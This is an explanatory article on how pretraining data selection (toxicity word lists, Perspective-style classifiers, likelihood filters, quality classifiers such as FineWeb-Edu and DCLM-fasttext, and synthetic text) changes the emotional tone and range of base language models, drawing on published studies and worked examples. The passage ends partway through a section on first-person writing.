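# How pretraining data filters and synthetic textbooks affect the emotional register of language models

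## How training text is selected and how emotion in a base model is measured

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing text, which its developers select. They drop web pages that a classifier scores as toxic, favour pages that resemble encyclopedias or lessons, and increasingly add explanatory text that other models wrote. Developers make these choices mostly to improve safety and test scores, but the choices also change how much anger, grief and affection the training text contains. They may therefore change the model's emotional register, meaning the kinds and intensities of emotion in what it writes. Few studies have measured this effect directly. Most measured something related, such as toxicity, sentiment or predictive accuracy, so any conclusion about emotion has to be inferred from those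 results.

### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, the longest stage, in which the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its internal numbers to better predict each next token. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled voice of its own. It follows the first line of a recipe with a recipe, and usually follows the opening of a furious letter with more fury. Many developers then add a shorter phase called midtraining, which continues training the base model on a smaller and more selected mix of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and preferences between answers.

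The Allen Institute for AI released the data for every training stage of its Olmo 3 model family, so the stages can be compared by size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion, and then training on 50 or 100 billion tokens of a mix rich in long documents. Base training took about 47 of the 56 days needed to train the family's first large reasoning model. By volume, then, such a model processes nearly all of its text about people's feelings before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

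Pretraining doesn't target emotion directly, but the prediction task gives a reason to expect it in a base model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, point out that a frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one, and that a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one. A model that tracks the writer's or character's state will therefore predict the next words better. On its own, this argument shows only that tracking emotion would help.

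Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, ran stories about 171 emotions through Google's Gemma 2 models at three sizes. In the base versions, which had no post-training, the internal patterns for different emotions already varied mainly along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant. This axis had a correlation of .71 to .72 with human ratings, compared with .76 to .78 in the post-trained versions. If this structure comes from the training text, changing the text might change it. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) also suggests this, proposing that examples of healthy emotional regulation be added to pretraining data, but it leaves the experiment to future work.

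### From web page to training text

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Web pages supplied 76% of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, and academic PDFs supplied 14%. The rest came from code, mathematics and encyclopedias.

Software first extracts the readable text from each page by stripping out the code. Rules then filter out unwanted documents. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents and removed sites on a blocklist of spam and adult addresses. They then dropped documents that were too short or too long, had too many symbols, were repetitive, contained common spam phrases or were not in English, which left 38.8 billion. None of these rules is based on emotion, but some may remove emotional writing because of its form. For example, a two-line post about a bad day could be dropped for being too short.

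The next step is deduplication, the removal of copies. The Olmo team deleted exact copies, then near-copies that differed only in things like headers, then long passages that recurred across documents, and ended with 9.7 billion documents. The order of steps varies between pipelines. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual sequence as quality filtering, deduplication and toxicity filtering. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) removes exact duplicates first, which reduces 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then applies its blocklist for spam and adult sites, which leaves 39.1 billion. The removal rate for one step is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what the earlier steps removed.

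Content filtering is the step that matters most for emotional register. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes filters that remove a particular kind of text from filters that keep one. A toxicity filter uses a word list or classifier to remove profane, insulting, threatening or sexually explicit text. A quality filter keeps documents that a classifier scores highly for educational value or for similarity to a chosen set of good text. Longpre and colleagues stress that "toxic" and "quality" here mean only that a document triggered a classifier. A human reader might disagree with the result, whether or not the classifier was triggered.

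Developers then decide how much of each kind of remaining text to use. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers. They chose the balance of topics by training many tiny models on different mixes, fitting equations that predict test performance from the mix, and picking the mix with the best predicted score. They could also upsample, which means repeating good documents. Their illustrative case drops the worst 40% of a topic and includes the best 5% seven times. The open Marin project uses much the same method at larger scale. It sorted 152 datasets into 200 buckets by topic and quality, then used just over 1,000 small training runs to set the weights (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*).

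Both projects aim to improve benchmark performance. The Olmo team prioritized tests of science, medicine, mathematics and code, and the resulting web mix leaned heavily towards science and software. Such a mix includes emotional writing only to the extent that it helps improve test scores.

The last ingredient is synthetic text, most of which the Olmo team kept for midtraining. It makes up about 58% of the midtraining tokens, going by the labels in the team's own listing. One part began as posts and comments from academically relevant Reddit forums, which GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrote as multiple-choice questions, a format that keeps little of the original tone. Other developers add synthetic text earlier. The pretraining corpus of *K2-V2* (2025), for example, includes 950 billion words of synthetic questions and answers.

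### Default tone and reachable range

A model's emotional register has two parts, which filtering may affect differently. Its default tone is the emotional character of its writing when the prompt calls for no particular emotion. Its reachable range is the set of emotions it can write convincingly when prompted. A model that usually writes flat, instructive prose could still write a convincing tirade for a story that calls for one.

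A rough way to see why the two can come apart is to treat the model's output as a mixture of types of text:

P(text) = Σᵢ P(type i) × P(text | type i)

A model's default tone depends on how often it produces each type of text, such as lessons or diary entries, and its emotional range depends on how well it writes each type. Removing most diaries from the training text directly makes the model produce them less often. It makes the model worse at writing them only if the remaining diaries are too few or too unlike those removed. This is an idealisation, because real models don't keep a list of text types, but it shows that experiments need to measure frequency and quality separately.

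Researchers can test a model's default tone fairly simply by giving it neutral openings and scoring many continuations. To test its range, they ask for specific emotions. *Don't Get Too Excited* (2025) prompted twelve open-weight models to simulate set emotional states, sometimes with example utterances, and scored the replies with a classifier. *AI with Emotions* (2025) gave the desired state as numbers, representing for example a moderately unpleasant and highly intense emotion, and compared them with a sentiment model's assessment of the answer. One of the models it tested, Gemini 1.5 Flash, sometimes dropped the role and replied that it was a language model, which looks more like a habit from assistant training than a gap in its emotional vocabulary.

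Tests that instruct a model to express an emotion suit models that follow instructions. A base model may continue "write an angry reply" as if it were the start of a list of writing exercises, so a fair test has to supply the opening of an angry reply and let the model continue it.

Prompting gives a lower bound on a model's emotional range, so failure on a prompt test is also weak evidence that an emotion is missing. In *VA-DPO*, Kim (2026) trained a small add-on to a post-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using pairs of sampled answers and favouring whichever came closer to a target emotion. This reduced the average distance to the target by 33% compared with instructions alone. Since the training pairs were samples of generated text, the model was probably already capable of much of that extra precision.

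### What the measures capture

The least compute-intensive way to measure emotion in text is to count words from a lexicon, a list of words labeled with emotions. This scales to trillions of tokens, but it misses emotion that the situation conveys. It also counts "I'm not angry" as anger. Sofroniew and colleagues gave a model a message in which a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain. As they raised the dose to dangerous levels, the model's internal signal for fear increased. No emotion word changed, so a lexicon would score every version the same.

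Sentiment classifiers score a text on a scale from negative to positive. Longpre and colleagues include sentiment among the statistics they compute for training documents. A sentiment score accounts for context better than a word count does, but it groups grief, contempt and panic together as negative. A corpus could therefore lose most of its anger and keep all its sadness with little change in average sentiment.

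Valence and arousal ratings add a second dimension. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how intense it is. Together they can represent "mildly downcast but calm", Kim's example of a target that a single label cannot express, as a point on a plane. Human ratings of valence can be very consistent. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters scored generated text on a 10-point scale, and the scores of every pair of raters correlated above 0.94. The text was easy to rate, though, because the researchers had steered the model, pushing its internal activity hard towards one emotion or another. The average score was 7.29 for positive targets and 1.08 for negative ones. Steering towards anger also produced exceptionally profane text. Anger and swearing may therefore be hard to separate in a model, which matters when a filter targets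 only swearing.

Arousal is less reliable than valence. In Hollowell's six models, the correlation between internal structure and human ratings ran from 0.71 to 0.78 for valence but from 0.36 to 0.67 for arousal. Kim's trained model matched its valence targets at 0.93 and its arousal targets at 0.75. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) traces part of the problem to the test stories. In the two models it examined, arousal correlations rose from 0.21 or less to at least 0.43 when the researchers switched to stories written by a different model. A reported fall in emotional intensity could therefore come from the test stories. Valence and arousal also don't clearly separate anger from fear, since both are unpleasant and intense. Psychologists often add a third dimension, dominance, to tell them apart, but *Don't Get Too Excited* leaves it out because text alone often doesn't reveal it.

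Researchers give models personality questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. The model answers how well statements such as "I get upset easily" apply, and researchers add up the answers to score traits such as neuroticism or agreeableness. The scores reflect how the model completes a questionnaire, which may differ from how it writes a letter or a story. They are even harder to interpret for a base model, because it has no fixed character to report on and its answers may depend on who the surrounding text implies is speaking.

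Loss avoids questions altogether. It measures how badly a model predicts an existing text:

L = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower L means better prediction. Ettinger and colleagues divide by bytes instead of tokens, which allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. Others report perplexity, the exponential of L. A perplexity of 12 means the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens.

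Loss is the natural measure for a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Comparing two models' loss on angry letters or bereavement memoirs gives evidence about their emotional range, provided their loss is also compared on neutral text by similar writers. Without that comparison, a higher loss may reflect slang, layout or subject matter. Loss on chosen emotional passages also doesn't measure default tone, because a model can predict a eulogy well and never write one unprompted.

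### How filtering changes the mix

The effect of a filter on the balance of text follows from simple arithmetic. Let wᵢ be the share of text type i in the original pool and kᵢ the fraction of that type that the filter keeps. The new share is

sᵢ = wᵢkᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼkⱼ

Only the ratios between the kept fractions affect the shares. A filter that keeps 60% of one type and 10% of another gives the same balance as one that keeps 30% and 5%, but leaves twice as much text. k can exceed 1 for a type that developers upsample.

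The numbers in the following example are invented. A pool of 10 trillion tokens consists of informational text, personal writing and fiction, and a quality filter keeps a very different share of each.

| Type of text | Share of pool | Fraction kept | Tokens left | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 50% | 30% | 1.5 trillion | about 81% |
| Personal writing | 30% | 5% | 150 billion | about 8% |
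| Fiction | 20% | 10% | 200 billion | about 11% |

Personal writing drops from nearly a third of the text to a twelfth, and there is now ten times as much informational text. A model trained on this mix should tend more towards explanation when the prompt doesn't call for another style. But 150 billion tokens of personal writing remain, about the length of a million novels. That may well be enough to learn how people write when they are jealous or heartbroken. If so, the model's default register would change far more than the range of registers it can write in.

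Real filters differ in the kinds of text they favour. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, labelled a web corpus of 200 billion tokens by format and selected the 30 billion highest-scoring tokens under each of two public quality classifiers, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the corpus, 16.2% of the FineWeb-Edu selection and 26.0% of the DCLM-fasttext selection. Creative writing fell from 1.9% to 1.3% with FineWeb-Edu and rose to 5.4% with DCLM-fasttext. These shares imply that FineWeb-Edu kept roughly 11% of the personal blogs and 63% of the encyclopedia-like "knowledge articles", while DCLM-fasttext kept about 17% of the blogs and 43% of the creative writing.

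The formula doesn't account for which documents the filter keeps within each type. Wettig and colleagues also trained a model on text with FineWeb-Edu's balance of topics and formats, but with documents drawn at random inside each category. Its perplexity on held-out text from the unfiltered corpus was 12.9, compared with 12.1 for a model trained without the filter and 14.7 for one trained on FineWeb-Edu's actual selection. Most of the increase in perplexity therefore came from the choice of documents within categories. In the invented example, the 5% of personal writing that survives would probably be the part that reads most like a lesson, and a model trained on 150 billion tokens of it could learn a much narrower range of feeling than one trained on 150 billion tokens of personal writing drawn at random.

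## Toxicity filters and the emotional text they remove

Toxicity filters usually remove less text than quality filters. They still matter for emotional register because they target swearing, insults, threats and sex, which also appear in ordinary writing by people who are angry, grieving, joking or in love. How much of that writing a filter removes depends on how it works. The simplest filters look for words on a list, while others score text with a classifier or use the probabilities a language model assigns to it.

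### Word lists

The best-known word-list filter belongs to the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which Google researchers built from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. The filter deleted any page that contained at least one word from a public list of obscene terms. The list comes from the stock-image company Shutterstock, which used it to keep unwanted words out of search suggestions. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* gives the test for including a word: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That test is sensible for autocomplete, but the list contains "sex", so the filter deletes an essay about how a marriage recovered after a child's death if the essay uses that word once.

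Because one match is enough, long documents are at much greater risk. If listed words turn up independently at a rate of r per word, the chance that a document of n words contains at least one is

P(removed) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a 400-word page has about a 4% chance of removal, a 3,000-word story has about a 26% chance, and an 80,000-word novel is almost certain to be removed. These figures are only a guide because real swearing comes in clusters, but C4 shows the same pattern. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, released the corpus with and without the word filter. The filter removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, so the average deleted page had about 1,400 tokens and the average surviving page about 430. The filter therefore disproportionately removed long-form writing, which includes most memoir and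 fiction.

Dodge and colleagues also grouped 100,000 of the deleted documents by vocabulary. Only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters. Other clusters covered medicine, health, law and politics. The researchers then read samples of deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the first sample and 36% of the second to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating, so the filter removed at least some harmless writing about love. However, the audit sorted documents by topic and didn't measure how much text expressing affection or grief the filter removed overall.

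The nearest evidence on how much emotional text a toxicity filter removes comes from Vent, a social network where people label their own posts with an emotion. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) checked Vent posts against 763 words from two public lists of obscene terms and found a listed word in 32% of angry posts and 10% of positive ones. A filter that deleted every match would keep 68% of the angry posts and 90% of the positive ones, lowering the ratio of angry to positive posts by about a quarter.

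Swearing is also a poor guide to hostility. *Determination of the Internet Anonymity Influence on the Level of Aggression* (2015) describes a study of messages on an anonymous Russian forum. Researchers found 175 aggressive messages with obscene words, 158 aggressive messages without them, and 218 messages that used profanity for non-aggressive purposes, such as expressing positive emotion. On this forum, a filter that caught all profanity would have removed more harmless messages than hostile ones and missed nearly half of the hostile ones.

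### Classifiers with a score threshold

A classifier can take context into account. The most widely used one in research is Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Annotators judged whether comments from online forums contained profanity, insults, threats or attacks on an identity group, and a model was trained to predict their judgments. The model gives each new text a score from 0 to 1, and developers delete documents that score above a threshold they choose. According to Longpre and colleagues, the service's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose.

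The score estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how much harm it does, and it reflects what annotators found objectionable in a comment thread. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) notes that swearwords used to show emotion or a sense of belonging can be mistaken for toxicity. The same probably applies to other emotional language. In the invented sentences below, the word-list matches are certain because both words are on C4's list, but the classifier triggers are guesses.

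| Tone | Invented sentence | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | "You lied to Mum while she was dying, you selfish coward." | Classifier: insult |
| Grief | "Dad was a stubborn old ass, and I'd give anything to argue with him again." | Word list: "ass" |
| Joking | "Watch the finale without me and I'll kill you." | Classifier: threat |
| Intimacy | "We hadn't had sex since the funeral, so we just held each other." | Word list: "sex" |
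| Distress | "I'm pathetic. I ruin everything I touch." | Classifier: insult |
| Contempt | "He thanked the nurses for their sacrifice, then cut their pay." | Probably none |

The last sentence is arguably the most hostile of the six, and it would probably pass both filters. Dodge and colleagues similarly note that hateful writing can rely on innuendo and contain no bad words.

Classifiers also disagree about what is toxic. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compares three of them on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people with Wikipedia entries. Perspective flagged 459 sentences at a threshold of 0.8, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a classifier from the pipeline for the open corpus Dolma flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 36% of those that the Dolma classifier flagged. Results from one toxicity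 filter therefore may not apply to another. All three removed under 1% of the mentions of people, while two quality filters removed between 11% and 45%. These sentences are unlike diaries, however, and the rates for personal writing could be quite different.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 29 papers that used Perspective to filter pretraining data and 61 that used it to evaluate what language models write. Jigsaw plans to end the service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, outside researchers won't be able to repeat those experiments with the same filter.

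### Filters based on a model's own probabilities

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, used a language model as the filter. They first trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on unfiltered text. They then wrote trigger phrases, which are short statements of the views they wanted to remove, mostly racist or nationalist ones. For each document d they took an excerpt from its beginning, added a trigger phrase t, and measured how probable the model found the phrase in that position:

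score(d) = maxₜ log p(t | d)

A white supremacist slogan is more likely to follow a white supremacist essay than a recipe, so the researchers scored each document by how likely such phrases were to follow it. After filtering the text with a word list, they removed documents that scored above −4.0, which took out 3.7% of the text.

Such a filter can catch a hateful essay that contains no slurs. It can also keep a eulogy full of swearing, since the swearing doesn't make a racist slogan more likely. But its precision was poor. Eleven colleagues labelled samples by hand and judged that, of the documents the method proposed to remove, 9% were harmful, 83% were harmless, and another 6% explained or argued against harmful views. The final filter was probably more precise, because the documents proposed for removal seem to have been the highest-scoring tenth and the final threshold removed fewer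 than that, but most of the documents it removed may still have been harmless.

The effect on emotion would depend on the trigger phrases. Political slogans should mainly remove political anger from the corpus, including angry replies to racism, since these may quote racist slogans. If a developer wrote triggers that expressed despair or jealousy, the method would tend to remove text in that mood. Ngo and colleagues didn't test this, and they found that triggers about sexism and homophobia worked less well than political ones.

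### What developers use

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models. They found that C4 and Falcon used word lists or other rules to filter harmful text, while Dolma, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen used toxicity classifiers. The reports for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, among others, didn't mention filtering for harm. The survey also found that developers had shifted their attention from this kind of filtering to post-training. Published descriptions are often too vague to show what a filter removes.

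Several newer open corpora filter by web address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. Olmo 3 and CuraWeb use similar blocklists. An address filter removes pornography in bulk but does not check the wording of a page, so a furious post on an ordinary blog should stay in the corpus. In a corpus that relies on this method, toxicity filtering probably removes little angry or grieving text, and any large effect on tone would have to come from how "quality" text is selected.

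### A controlled comparison

The fullest published test of toxicity filtering on a base model is still the 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, varying the data's age, sources or filtering one at a time. For the toxicity tests they used C4, without its original word filter, and the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes books, forums and academic papers. They deleted documents that Perspective scored above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3, and trained a separate model for each threshold. For another model, they filtered the data with C4's word list. They also tried an inverse filter, which deletes the documents with the lowest toxicity scores.

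"A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data" found that high-toxicity documents were 2.5 times as long as average in C4 and 3.5 times as long in the Pile. They also scored higher on quality than low-toxicity documents. Much of this is due to books, which had the most profane, toxic and sexual content of any source in the Pile and also ranked near the top for quality. A strict toxicity filter therefore removes abusive comments along with a lot of long, well-edited prose in which characters swear, fight and sleep together. Losing that prose may be the filter's most harmful effect on a model's emotional range.

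The main results for C4 were as follows. Changes in question answering and in recognising toxicity are relative to the unfiltered model.

| Filter | Text kept | Question answering | Toxic output after harmless openings | Toxic output after toxic openings | Recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92% | +1.7% | 49.6% | 87.8% | +1.4% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 41.8% | 84.6% | 0 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% | 40.3% | 81.1% | −0.9% |
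| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% | 34.8% | 71.3% | −1.6% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% | 30.0% | 65.2% | −1.8% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% | 19.8% | 55.0% | −5.2% |
| Word list | 79% | not reported | 31.8% | 74.7% | −1.8% |

To measure toxic output, the researchers sampled 25 continuations of each text opening from each base model and counted the openings for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. Harmless openings roughly test a model's default tone, while toxic ones roughly test the range of tones it can reach. The strictest filter cut toxic output by about half after harmless openings and by about a third after toxic ones. So the model became much less likely to turn hostile unprompted, but it still produced hostile text for more than half of the toxic openings. The gap was similar in the Pile, where the strictest filter cut toxic output by 29% after harmless openings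 and by 12% after toxic ones.

These figures are limited because Perspective both filtered the training text and scored the output. A model that replaced swearing with icy sarcasm would score as much less toxic. A single toxic continuation in 25 also shows only that a model can produce toxic language, which is easier than writing a convincing quarrel.

To test recognition, the researchers trained each model further on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, then tested it on new ones. The filtered models still did worse. The loss was small on two test sets but much larger on a collection of hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers. In its hardest round, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 under the strictest filter, on a scale where 50 is chance. The inverse filter gave the best result on every test of recognition. Removing hostile text from pretraining therefore seems to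 make a model worse at telling subtle hostility from harmless text. If the same is true of emotion generally, a heavily filtered model might miss the anger in a politely worded complaint, but nobody has tested this.

The drop in question answering is harder to interpret. Longpre and colleagues say it may simply reflect the smaller amount of text. But their strictest quality filter removed more than half of C4 and scores still rose slightly, so the kind of text removed probably matters too. They did only one training run per setting, so differences of a percent or so are unreliable.

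Longpre and colleagues measured the sentiment of the training documents but not of the text the models wrote. Documents from more recent crawls were more positive and slightly less toxic, but this reflects how the web changed over time, not the effect of filtering. The only emotion the study tested was the hostility that Perspective detects.

Toxicity filters probably remove angry text more than other emotional text, because anger often comes with swearing, insults and threats. A filtered model's default tone is therefore likely to be less angry, and its angriest writing may be weaker or more formal. Filters probably remove less contempt, since people can express it politely, so a filtered model might be better at expressing polite contempt than open anger. Most text expressing quiet grief or fear probably passes the filters, unless it is in a long document removed for some other reason.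 However, filters may remove text in which distressed people insult themselves, which could make the rawer kinds of distress rarer.

One result suggests that filtering makes models worse at predicting fiction, even in passages that contain none of the filtered words. Ngo and colleagues trained two models of 128 million parameters, one on unfiltered text and one on text filtered by a word list, and tested both on LAMBADA, where a model has to guess the last word of a passage from a novel. The unfiltered model got 49.0% right and the filtered one 46.2%. The scores barely changed when the researchers removed the test passages that contained listed words, so those words don't explain the gap. The filtered model may have done worse because the filter deleted stories along with the listed words, or just because it had less text to train on. Both models were tiny by current standards, and LAMBADA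 tests how well a model follows a story but doesn't measure emotion separately.

A more direct test would be to train base models on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text and compare their loss on emotional and neutral writing. It should also compare the models after post-training, because the effects can reverse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), adding text from the forum 4chan made a base model more toxic, but less toxic once researchers steered it.

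### Narrower filters

Some newer filters target dangerous knowledge, regardless of tone. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to find information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed the documents it flagged, and pretrained new models from scratch. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. Perplexity on prose did not change significantly. The filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples, so the drop in accuracy can't be due to a smaller dataset, a possibility that complicates the toxicity results.

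A filter like this is unlikely to remove a breakup letter, even one with crude language. It could remove a thriller with a detailed passage on nerve agents, but such books make up very little of the emotional writing on the web, so filtering for safety doesn't have to make a model blander. Chen and colleagues didn't measure tone, though, and average perplexity on prose could hide a small loss in one kind of writing.

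Filters can also be narrower in how much they cut at a time. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, labelled individual tokens instead of whole documents. In one version, the model still reads a flagged token as context but doesn't learn to predict it. The training loss becomes

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / Σₜ mₜ

where mₜ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. In a second version, a placeholder also hides the flagged token from the model. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. At 521 million parameters, filtering tokens did as much damage to medical prediction as filtering documents, with less damage to biology.

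Applied to profanity, token filtering would let the model learn the affection and regret in the invented sentence about the stubborn father while skipping one word. But the method is so thorough that the model might write grief well and be almost unable to swear. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, hiding the flagged tokens hurt medical prediction as much as cutting training compute 7,000-fold would, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Anger would also be harder to label than medicine, which has its own vocabulary, because a sentence like "Don't ever contact me again" is plainly angry without containing any angry words.

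## Quality classifiers that favour encyclopedic and educational text

Quality classifiers usually remove far more text than toxicity filters do, and they can reject pages that contain nothing offensive. A widow's blog post about her first winter alone, for example, could get a low score because it doesn't resemble an encyclopedia article or a lesson. How often this happens depends mainly on which texts the developers used as examples of good writing.

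### How a quality classifier works

Developers choose reference text that they consider good and train a small classifier to tell it from random web pages. They then use the classifier to score every page in the crawl and keep those above a threshold.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier from OpenAI's published description. They trained it to distinguish high-quality text from ordinary web text. The high-quality examples were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and OpenWebText, an open copy of a dataset of web pages that were popular on Reddit. The contrasting examples were 240 million words from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. The classifier gave each word or short phrase a weight, added up the weights for each document, and told the two kinds of text apart with 91.7% accuracy.

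When the two kinds of text are equally common in the training examples, an ideal classifier of this sort would give document d the score

score(d) = r(d) / (r(d) + q(d))

where r(d) is the probability of the document among reference texts and q(d) is its probability among random web pages. Nothing in this formula refers to emotion. The phrase "I miss you so much" lowers a score if it is more common on ordinary web pages than in the reference text, and raises it if it is less common. Grief written in the style of a novel could therefore score well when the reference text includes novels, while the same grief in the style of a blog post scores badly.

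### What counts as good text

The best-known classifiers used quite different reference text.

| Classifier | Examples of good text |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Wikipedia, books, and web pages popular on Reddit |
| PaLM and GLaM (Google) | Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites |
| LLaMA (Meta) | Pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references |
| FineWeb-Edu (Hugging Face) | Web pages that a language model rated as educational |
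| DCLM-fasttext | Mostly GPT-4 conversations, plus posts from a Reddit forum |

The reference text for both GPT-3 and PaLM included books, so it is not uniformly calm. The Reddit-based part of GPT-3's reference text also contains plenty of emotive material, but much of it is journalism. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the web domains in OpenWebText supply 75% of its documents, with the BBC and the Guardian supplying the most. They cite earlier research showing that articles shared widely online tend to provoke awe, anger or anxiety. A news article written in calm prose can still provoke anger, so a classifier trained on such articles may favour reports of emotion over direct expressions of it. LLaMA's classifier had no books among its examples, which probably made it less favourable to fiction.

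FineWeb-Edu selects pages by their educational quality rather than their resemblance to a reference collection. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used Meta's Llama 3 to score 460,000 random web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. The team then trained a much smaller classifier on these scores and ran it over 15 trillion tokens of web text. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens and a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, or about 9% and 36% of the total. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 therefore removes more than a quarter of the original text. Even a superbly written letter to a dead father would probably get a low score because it teaches nothing.

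Developers still use this method. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese project that rebuilt the FineWeb-Edu procedure using Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, as the rater. The training data in *EngGPT2* (2026) includes FineWeb-Edu itself.

DCLM-fasttext comes from DataComp for Language Models (DCLM), a public testbed for comparing training datasets. Wettig and colleagues describe the classifier's reference text as mostly GPT-4 conversations. The rest came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of difficult subjects. The classifier therefore favours helpful, conversational answers, which need not be neutral in tone. Forum posts can be informal, funny or irritable and still resemble the reference text.

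### What the classifiers keep

Wettig and colleagues show in the most detail how these choices affect the mix. Each classifier selected 15% of the same web corpus, so a type of text gained share if the classifier kept more than 15% of it. The fractions below are calculated from their published shares.

| Type of text | Share of corpus | Kept by FineWeb-Edu | Kept by DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
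| Encyclopedia-like articles | 3.6% | 63% | 29% |
| Professional nonfiction | 6.6% | 31% | 25% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 22% | 48% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 11% | 17% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 10% | 43% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 8% | 22% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 2% | 10% |

FineWeb-Edu's filter should make a model's default tone calmer. It more than quadruples the share of encyclopedia-like articles, a category defined partly by its objective and neutral style. It removes nearly all the reviews, where customers rave and complain, and keeps only about 4% of pages about family, friends and relationships.

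Emotion remains a subject in the selected text, however. The share of pages about health, including mental health, rises from 6.5% to 14.3%, and the share about religion from 4.8% to 8.1%. The share of professional nonfiction, which includes memoirs and obituaries, roughly doubles. The training data would still include a lot of text about bereavement, but more of it would probably explain grief or describe someone else's. A model trained on it might learn facts about an emotion better than how people express it while feeling it.

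DCLM-fasttext has almost the opposite effect on several kinds of emotional text. It nearly triples the share of creative writing, more than triples that of question-and-answer forums, doubles that of transcripts (which include interviews and films), and raises that of comment sections by half. The share of pages on adult topics rises slightly, from 1.1% to 1.3%, whereas FineWeb-Edu removes almost all of them. Developers describe both classifiers as measuring quality, but the two can push a model's emotional register in different directions.

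DCLM-fasttext changes the data more than these shares suggest. A model trained on its selection had a perplexity of 14.0 on ordinary web text, compared with 12.1 without the filter. Wettig and colleagues found that, as with FineWeb-Edu, most of the increase came from which stories, blogs and comments the classifier picked. Random picks with the same balance of topics and formats gave a perplexity of only 12.5. The classifier favours text that resembles GPT-4's answers, so it may pick stories with tidy plots and considerate narrators, but the study did not examine this.

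The audit's format labels are another limit. They came from a classifier that matched a much larger model in about 92% of clear cases, and in about 80% for the least reliable category. More importantly, the labels identify the kind of page, not its emotional content. A more direct audit could run each quality classifier on the self-labelled posts from Vent and compare the scores of angry, sad and affectionate posts of similar length.

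### First-person writing

Gururangan and colleagues came closer to measuring how a quality classifier treats personal expression. They collected 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers and scored them with their copy of GPT-3's classifier. They then used 10,000 opinion pieces to estimate how much each feature changed the score when the others were held constant.

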